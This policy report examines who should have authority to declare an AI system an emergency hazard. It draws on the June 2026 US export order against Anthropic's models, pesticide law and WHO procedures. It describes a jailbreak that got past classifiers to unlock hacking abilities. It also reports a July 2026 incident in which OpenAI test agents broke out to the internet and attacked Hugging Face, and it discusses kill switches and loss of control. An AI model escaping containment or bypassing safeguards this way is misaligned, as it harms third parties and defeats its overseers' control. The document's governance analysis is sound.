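# Who should have authority to declare an AI system an emergency hazard

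## What it means to declare an AI system an emergency hazard

An emergency declaration for artificial intelligence is an official finding that a named AI system, or a named event involving AI systems, is dangerous enough for a government to restrict or stop it at once. Such declarations are familiar in public health and product safety but new in AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the American instruments written for AI lets anyone halt a system already in operation.

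Suppose that on a Friday evening a security firm with a good record tells a government about a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. The firm says this one gets a widely used model to write working attacks on hospital networks. Hospitals and the people who defend their networks use the same model every day. Nobody in government has reproduced the finding. A careful test would take a week or two, and criminals may already have the prompt. Someone has to decide within hours whether the model stays online.

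### Assessing, declaring and ordering

That decision involves three acts, though people often talk about it as one, "pulling the plug". Somebody has to assess the danger: whether the jailbreak works, how much it helps an attacker, and whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Somebody has to declare the hazard, which means formally finding that the facts meet a legal test. And somebody has to order a measure in response.

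Assessing a hazard, declaring an emergency and ordering a response are different kinds of work. A technical team can report that it is 70 per cent sure of its assessment, but a declaration either makes the emergency power available or doesn't. An order is a choice among measures, and officials can choose badly even when the assessment was right, for instance by shutting down the whole model when blocking one type of request would have been enough.

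US pesticide law gives all three acts to one official. According to a Department of Justice brief, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weighs the risks of continued use against the benefits, finds an "imminent hazard" and suspends the product, although the manufacturer can delay the suspension by requesting a quick hearing. International health law divides the acts among different parties. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, a committee of experts advises, the Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and national governments carry out the recommended measures. A government can also issue an order without a public declaration. In June 2026, a US directive led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models and, by Perez's account, the government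 disclosed no specific national-security finding.

A single body with this authority can act in an afternoon, and everyone knows who is responsible, but nobody else is there to catch its mistakes. If the authority is split among several bodies, they can catch each other's mistakes, but they have to hand work over to one another, and each may wait for another to act.

Perez divides the problem slightly differently, into what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The two schemes fit together fairly well. Whose knowledge counts is a question about assessment, the required evidence is the test for a declaration, and the other two concern the order. Technical possibility, which only Perez includes, matters a good deal for AI.

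### How an emergency power differs from licensing and testing

Under a licensing scheme, every model of a certain kind needs approval before release, so it stays off the market until the regulator acts. An emergency power usually concerns one system that people are already using, which keeps running unless an official intervenes. Emergency decisions therefore need to be made faster than licensing decisions.

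A government can have the authority to test or license AI systems without the authority to shut one down in an emergency, and vice versa. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the two as separate recommendations, one for independent safety testing and verification through training, development and deployment, and the other for state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A federal executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Perez notes that it also doesn't identify who may order a deployed model halted.

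Still, the two powers depend on each other. A model can pass every test before release and become an emergency three months later, when someone finds a new jailbreak, so officials still need the power to stop it. But without earlier test results, they would have nothing to start from in an emergency. The means of stopping a model also have to exist beforehand. The California recommendations would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would have top AI firms build a shutdown switch that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

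### When a hazard becomes an emergency

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation whose members are mostly rich democracies. On the definitions in Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

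- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of how critical infrastructure runs;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses count as hazards. The Friday report, if true, describes a hazard, which becomes an incident when the first hospital goes down.

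"Hazard" is far too broad a term to serve as a legal trigger. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news reports into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the number of incidents and hazards at around ten a day in one passage and thirty in another. If a law let officials shut down a system whenever a hazard existed, they could use it almost all the time.

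A hazard must meet further conditions to count as an emergency, including severity and urgency. Severity is the easiest to define. Perset and Aranda define a "serious AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, disruption of a whole community beyond its ability to cope, or other grave harms. None of their definitions specifies how soon the harm would come, so a model that might contribute to deaths over the next decade and one that might do so within days can both be serious hazards.

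Pesticide law shows how a legislature can define a hazard by measuring the danger against the time the ordinary procedure takes. Under the US Code (Government Printing Office, 2008), an imminent hazard exists when continued use of a pesticide during the time a cancellation proceeding takes would be likely to do unreasonable harm. The EPA's rules apply a similar test to emergencies. If a hazard is imminent but not an emergency, the agency notifies the manufacturer and an expedited hearing is available before suspension, according to the eCFR's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*. If there is no time even for that hearing, the agency can suspend first and notify afterwards, and the suspension stays in force during the hearing, according to the rule reprinted in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Emergency order* (2022).

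Whether a harm is an emergency in this sense depends on how long the normal procedure for dealing with it takes. Harm expected in a month is an emergency if the procedure takes a year, but not if it takes a week. The United States has no normal federal procedure for withdrawing an AI model, so there is nothing to measure urgency against. Legislators would have to create such a procedure or write a test based only on the speed and severity of the harm.

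In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked the US government to set "red-lines" or triggers in advance for time-sensitive threats. One of their three scenarios was a jailbreak that helps users develop biological weapons. A year later, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) still found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against its operator's intentions in a way the operator can't readily stop.

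### Declaring an event and declaring a product

An outbreak is an event that moves from place to place and has no manufacturer to serve with a legal notice, so a declaration about one addresses many governments at once. The reason for the declaration disappears when the outbreak dies down. A pesticide, by contrast, is a product with a name, a registration and an owner. The order goes to the owner, who can contest it and may be able to fix the problem.

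An AI model resembles the pesticide when the model responsible is known. In the Friday case there is a developer to telephone, who may be able to block the jailbreak. But the responsible model may be unknown at first. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when some 1,200 AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, Perez reports. During those four days nobody knew which model to name, so nobody could have issued a sound declaration against one, but someone could have declared much earlier that an AI-driven intrusion was under way.

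The OECD's definitions also treat a hazard as an event or circumstance. Perset and Aranda add that hazards are "not simply AI models in general" but also lie in the design, training and operating context of a system. The same model might be a hazard when it has passwords to a hospital network and harmless in a sealed test environment. A declaration that names only the model risks being too broad, because it covers the sealed environment as well. It can also be too narrow, if the hazard comes from a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model too.

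A law for AI probably needs to let officials declare an event an emergency while its source is unknown, then name the product once they have traced the event to it. The danger of declaring an event without naming a product is that there is no obvious limit on whom the resulting orders may reach, and it isn't obvious who would have a reason to challenge them.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

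What an order can achieve depends heavily on where the model runs. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and users only send requests and receive answers. The operator can close one account, refuse one kind of request, or withdraw the model from everyone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward, technically, for AI systems confined to data centers.

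Resistance from the model matters less here than one might expect, because the model can only output a request, such as to send an email, and ordinary software has to execute it. As Perez explains, whoever controls that software can revoke a password or cut a connection whatever the model outputs. This is harder when nobody knows which passwords and accounts the agent has acquired.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that an AI system could be stopped at many levels, from chips and data centers to networks and software, and that a different party may control each. At every level the measure can be narrow or broad, and broader measures interrupt more unrelated work, as when power is cut to a whole data center rather than to one chip. If someone is misusing a commercial model, blocking an internet address or restricting access may be enough. An agent that has escaped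 without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, and coordination among the parties that control them.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. A government can order the developer to take the files down and cloud companies to stop offering the model. Neither order switches off a copy on a private machine, because the developer has no connection to it. Users can also modify their copies with little oversight, which, as Somani and colleagues observe, makes dangerous behaviour harder to detect. Theft has much the same effect on a closed model. Wasil and colleagues warned that leaked or stolen weights could significantly undermine a government's ability to respond.

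*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses closed weights, adapts them for commercial hacking work and runs the result on rented machines. The developer has a contract with the firm but cannot shut the system down itself. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites where copies could run are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. Cutting the electricity is a weak fallback, partly because backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision, a fair criticism that applies to the whole debate over authority.

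Declaring an open-weight model an emergency hazard can still be useful, because a declaration can warn people even when no order can stop the model from being used. Hospitals that know about an attack method, for example, can fix the vulnerability it exploits. But emergency power over the model itself is weakest when the weights are open, so a government that worries about these models has to do much of its work before release.

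### False alarms and missed alarms

Officials in the Friday case can make two mistakes. They can stop a model that was safe enough, which is a false alarm, or leave a dangerous one running, which is a missed alarm. People make both mistakes even with very simple machines. Perez describes how a man fell and was caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. But pressing the same button unnecessarily can injure riders. On British trains, where passengers can pull an alarm, one operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018 and more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

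No rule can eliminate both missed alarms and false ones, as simple arithmetic shows. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the harm from a missed alarm and *F* the harm from a false one. Stopping the model carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it running carries an expected harm of *pM*, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed alarm would be nine times as harmful as a false one, officials should act whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent, and in cases close to that threshold they will be wrong about nine times in ten. Requiring declarations to be correct most of the time would lead to more missed alarms in such cases.

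The formula is only as good as the estimate of *M*, which for a new kind of system may be little better than a guess. It still shows how a government's choice of order affects the evidence it needs. A narrower or shorter order does less damage if the alarm is false. Halving *F* in the example lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent. An order that leaves downloaded copies running prevents only part of *M*, so it needs stronger evidence.

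It is hard to tell from the record so far whether officials are more likely to miss an emergency or to declare one needlessly. Perez had two language models code reported cases of AI harm and found that in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. That figure doesn't measure missed emergencies, because the cases include deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, most of which no one would call emergencies. A database of harms also can't contain false alarms, because a model that officials stopped needlessly caused no harm to record. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, fears that worry about catastrophic AI risk will make emergency powers routine among state and federal officials before any actual emergency occurs. Needless stops would also tend to make people take later declarations less seriously, even when the emergency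 is real.

Several lawmakers want some such power, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, judge that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The officials who have the Friday report still need to know whether the declaration can be made by a minister, a technical agency, a court or someone outside the country. They also need to know whether one credible report is enough evidence or a government laboratory must first reproduce the jailbreak, and how long the order lasts if nobody renews it. If the developer, or a hospital that relied on the model, wants to appeal, officials need to know where they can do so and whether the model stays off in the meantime.

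## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, US officials faced a decision much like the one about the hospital networks. A trusted company had told them about a jailbreak in a new and widely used AI model that people were also using to defend computer networks. The officials acted in less than a day. They had no law written for stopping a dangerous AI model, so they used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country. Two models went offline worldwide, and the government took eighteen days to lift the last of its restrictions.

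### From release to restoration

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced a similar model but judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

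In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, American and British government testers joined private firms and Anthropic's own staff in trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Reuters's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source on Anthropic's side said only that officials knew the launch date and did not object.

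On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. President Trump approved cutting access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and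 users had lost access by about 10 pm.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. If the account of the 1 pm call is right, officials had wanted this outcome from the start.

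Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials at the Commerce Department. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

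### How an export rule reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually changes these rules publicly and for every exporter. But it can also send one company a private letter, which export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one nearly as broad as the June 2026 order.

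Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of the 2018 act that lets an agency place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The first provision is an odd basis for the letter, which applied to every foreign national and so also covered civilian users such as a hospital in Lyon.

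The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an American company gives controlled chip designs to a visiting foreign engineer, the law treats the designs as exported.

Whether the rule covers someone who types a question into Fable 5 depends on what counts as a "release". Fable is a hosted model, so the user receives only text, not the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, calling that a release is a stretch. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself reveal it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

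The government's best reply is probably that repeated access might transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

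*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the weights, the outputs and access to the running model, and the government's case under export law differs in strength for each. The weights are plainly technology, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Some outputs might also count as technology if they contain information necessary for building a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. The government's case is weakest for access. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

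Rozenshtein still called the legal framework plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on the framework.

Even if the order had read export law correctly, that law would have been a poor fit for the danger, because it restricts who may receive a technology. If the jailbreak really turned Fable into a weapon, it did so for criminals in the United States as well as abroad, yet the letter left Americans free to use both models. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users. A company that checked passports could have fully complied with the letter while keeping the jailbreak available to some 300 million people.

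### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's side in a post on X the day after the letter. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that Amodei refused and the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also reports his view that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

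Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said on 12 June that the bypass had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight produced the same demonstration.

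Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had worked with publicly known vulnerabilities and with flaws they had planted in code themselves. According to Fortune (2026), she thought the jailbreak was easy to perform but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers. Her assessment calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her, although she had also held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity.

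The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were ordinary, but they don't show how much further someone could have pushed the same bypass, which seems to be what worried the government. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. That argument works only if the bypass gave users something close to Mythos's full abilities, and Anthropic says it gave them no abilities unique to Mythos.

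A competent laboratory could have tested this by trying the bypass on harder tasks that weaker models fail. If users could get the same help from eight other models, taking Fable offline prevented almost no harm, and the order was a very expensive false alarm. But if the bypass opened up everything Mythos could do, a one-day response was about right.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would be the natural place to run such a test. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the US law firm Spencer Fane, repeats the phrase, but only in summarizing Anthropic's announcement. So the public knows CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic, which reported it on the day it settled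 with the government. If the report is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because the department's own testers endorsed the safeguards that were in place on 12 June. It doesn't quite settle the matter, since safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious flaw.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler's testimony doesn't make clear whether CAISI tested Amazon's bypass before the letter went out. The letter was sent less than 24 hours after Amazon's first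 call, so any such test must have been quick.

The White House also acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, the news site Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Still, such a suspicion would explain two puzzling features of the order. Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, which has little to do with a bypass that helps people find bugs. He also included Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which never had Fable's full safeguards to bypass. If China was the real concern, the evidence that Anthropic, Moussouris and the 80 experts spent two weeks rebutting was not the main reason for the order.

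The two accounts of whether Anthropic declined to fix the problem differ less than they appear to. Officials asked the company to pull the model, and it didn't. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and says officials never gave it the details. Within three weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, so a fix was possible, as Sacks had said. The new classifier also blocks more of users' harmless requests during everyday programming.

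### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the same administration. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the terms, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion.

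Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that shuts a company out of military contracts. The formal determination is dated 3 March, though some accounts date the label to February, the month of the ultimatum. In its court brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received a notice on 4 March and the determination only on 19 March.

Hegseth used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

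The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

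That second label remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues, among other things, that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

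Neither court was ruling on the June export order, but the dispute made many people suspect that the order was part of the same conflict. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order, writing that every passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, as Rozenshtein reports. Another senior Pentagon official had called Amodei a liar with "a god-complex". Commerce also sent its letter to only one company, though others sold models with strong hacking abilities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the government really believed such restrictions were necessary, it should have written to the other laboratories too.

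Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technology. Officials also argued that no other model had reached Mythos's level. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The administration was evidently worried about powerful models in general by then, not only Anthropic's, which gives the officials' account some support. But OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own.

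On this evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the motive shouldn't matter, because even a sound technical case needs a structured process. A practical reason to agree is that when officials keep their reasons private, outsiders can't tell a careful decision from a vindictive one, so they will be just as suspicious of the next declaration even if it is honest.

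### The price of getting the models back

The order ended in a negotiated settlement. According to Fortune (2026), officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, and a co-founder, Tom Brown, dealt with Lutnick.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It also began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

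It is hard to say how much of this the order achieved. The new classifier clearly resulted from it. The promised early testing partly continues what Anthropic was already doing. By its own account, the company had worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years, and Fable 5 had gone through them.

The letter's larger effect may have been on other developers. The president's executive order, signed ten days before the letter, had made government reviews of new frontier models voluntary. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination ...". In June a person familiar with the matter had described the situation to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". People who think frontier models need mandatory review might welcome that, but developers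 still have no way to find out what they must do to avoid a similar letter.

Some US allies had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems, and they lost access overnight along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The article also notes that a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier had said that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which American forces depend.

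### What was missing

The government deserves some sympathy. It had a warning from a credible source, a model that was already public, and no statute designed for the situation. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have had no option except private, one-off directives. Anthropic, for its part, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to the process, which lacked several things that one would expect in an emergency power:

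- Public reasons. The world learned of the order from Anthropic, not from the government. Lutnick named a general risk in the letter but no facts that would let anyone check it.
- Independent validation. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place and said that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their sign-off for an "is informed" letter. It is therefore easier for BIS to impose a ban than to grant an exception to one.
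- A graded option. Officials could have asked for extra monitoring while Anthropic built a patch, or let vetted defenders keep Mythos from the start. The partial approval of 26 June shows that they could write a narrower order when they wanted to.
- An end date. The licence requirement applied "until further notice". Four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift it and who would decide, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). When he did lift it, he reserved the right to bring it back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and Spencer Fane found no criteria for that either.
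- A route of appeal. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but that meant asking the department that had just imposed the ban. The letter of 30 June provides for no notice, hearing or appeal if Commerce acts again. Customers who lost the service had no part in the process at all.

Urgency explains only some of these gaps. Officials with a few hours to decide can't wait for a second laboratory to repeat the test, but they can still write down what they believe and why, and have the order expire on a set date unless someone has checked their claims by then.

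## How a public health emergency is declared

Most of what was missing from the June order has been in international health law for almost twenty years. Under the International Health Regulations (2005), or IHR, the World Health Organization (WHO) must apply written criteria, hear the affected country, publish its decision and set an end date for its recommendations. WHO's member states rewrote the Regulations after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, and the new version took effect in June 2007. It binds 197 states. The drafters kept it broad to cover dangers nobody had seen yet, and it applies whether the cause is a virus, a chemical leak or a radioactive release.

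### How a report reaches WHO

A declaration usually starts with a government looking at something on its own territory. Officials must assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours. They use a decision chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which contains four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
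- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza without going through the questions.

The question about travel and trade fits one purpose of the Regulations, which is to prevent needless interference with trade. It is a strange question for a health test because the answer depends on how other governments will react as well as on how dangerous the disease is. However, a country about to lose its export markets over a minor outbreak may want WHO involved.

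WHO also collects reports from other sources. In an average month, its staff detect about 1,000 relevant signals, record 35 new events and carry out only five rapid risk assessments (WHO, 2023). Judging by the OECD's news monitor, a government watching for AI emergencies might have to do a similar amount of sifting.

Before WHO acts on a report from someone other than the government concerned, it must put the report to that government and try to verify it. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply, and WHO can keep its source secret only with good reason. If the government turns down an offer of help with the assessment and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show Anthropic what Amazon's researchers had found before sending its letter in June 2026. With the same 24-hour deadline,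 this would have delayed the letter by a day at most.

### A test of the four questions

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether officials apply Annex 2 consistently. Starting in November 2009, they sent ten invented events to the national offices that handle notifications in 193 countries, and 142 replied. The events included arsenic in drinking water, a pneumonia that killed health workers and an accident that caused blast and burn injuries. For each event, the offices answered Annex 2's four questions and decided whether it was notifiable. Seven international experts did the same, and the researchers used an answer as the standard if at least five experts agreed on it.

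The experts judged five events notifiable and four not, and they split over an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. A median of 82 per cent of the offices agreed with them on the five notifiable events, compared with 51 per cent, close to chance, on the four that weren't. The typical office correctly identified four of the five events that needed reporting but only two of the four that didn't.

Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. Nearly everyone agreed that heavy arsenic contamination was serious. But in five of the nine events where the questions applied, the offices split almost evenly on whether there was "a significant risk of international spread". One event was a local outbreak of a bacterium resistant to every antibiotic. Most offices called it serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also unusual, and the experts disagreed about that.

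About 64 per cent of the offices also broke the rule about two yes answers at least once, and overall they reported fewer events than their own answers required. This seems to have helped, because if they had followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have cleared only one of the four harmless events and would not have caught significantly more of the others.

The study probably overstates how well Annex 2 catches emergencies in practice. Respondents did not have to report a real outbreak that might embarrass a minister or deter tourists, and some may have felt that over-reporting was the more acceptable mistake. WHO funded the work and employed two of the five researchers. A WHO audit from the same period found that the national offices were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues attribute this to obstacles within countries, not to the questions in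 Annex 2.

They weren't very worried about needless notifications as long as the total stayed low, which is reasonable because each one takes WHO's staff some hours of work. A test this loose would be a bad trigger for taking an AI model offline, because every false alarm would cut off all the model's users. They proposed fixing Annex 2 with more worked examples and clearer definitions. The same fix would suit an AI law, since legislators are likely to use the same words, "serious" and "significant".

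### The Director-General's decision

A notification only prompts WHO to look at an event. The Director-General decides whether it is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, put public health in other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths.

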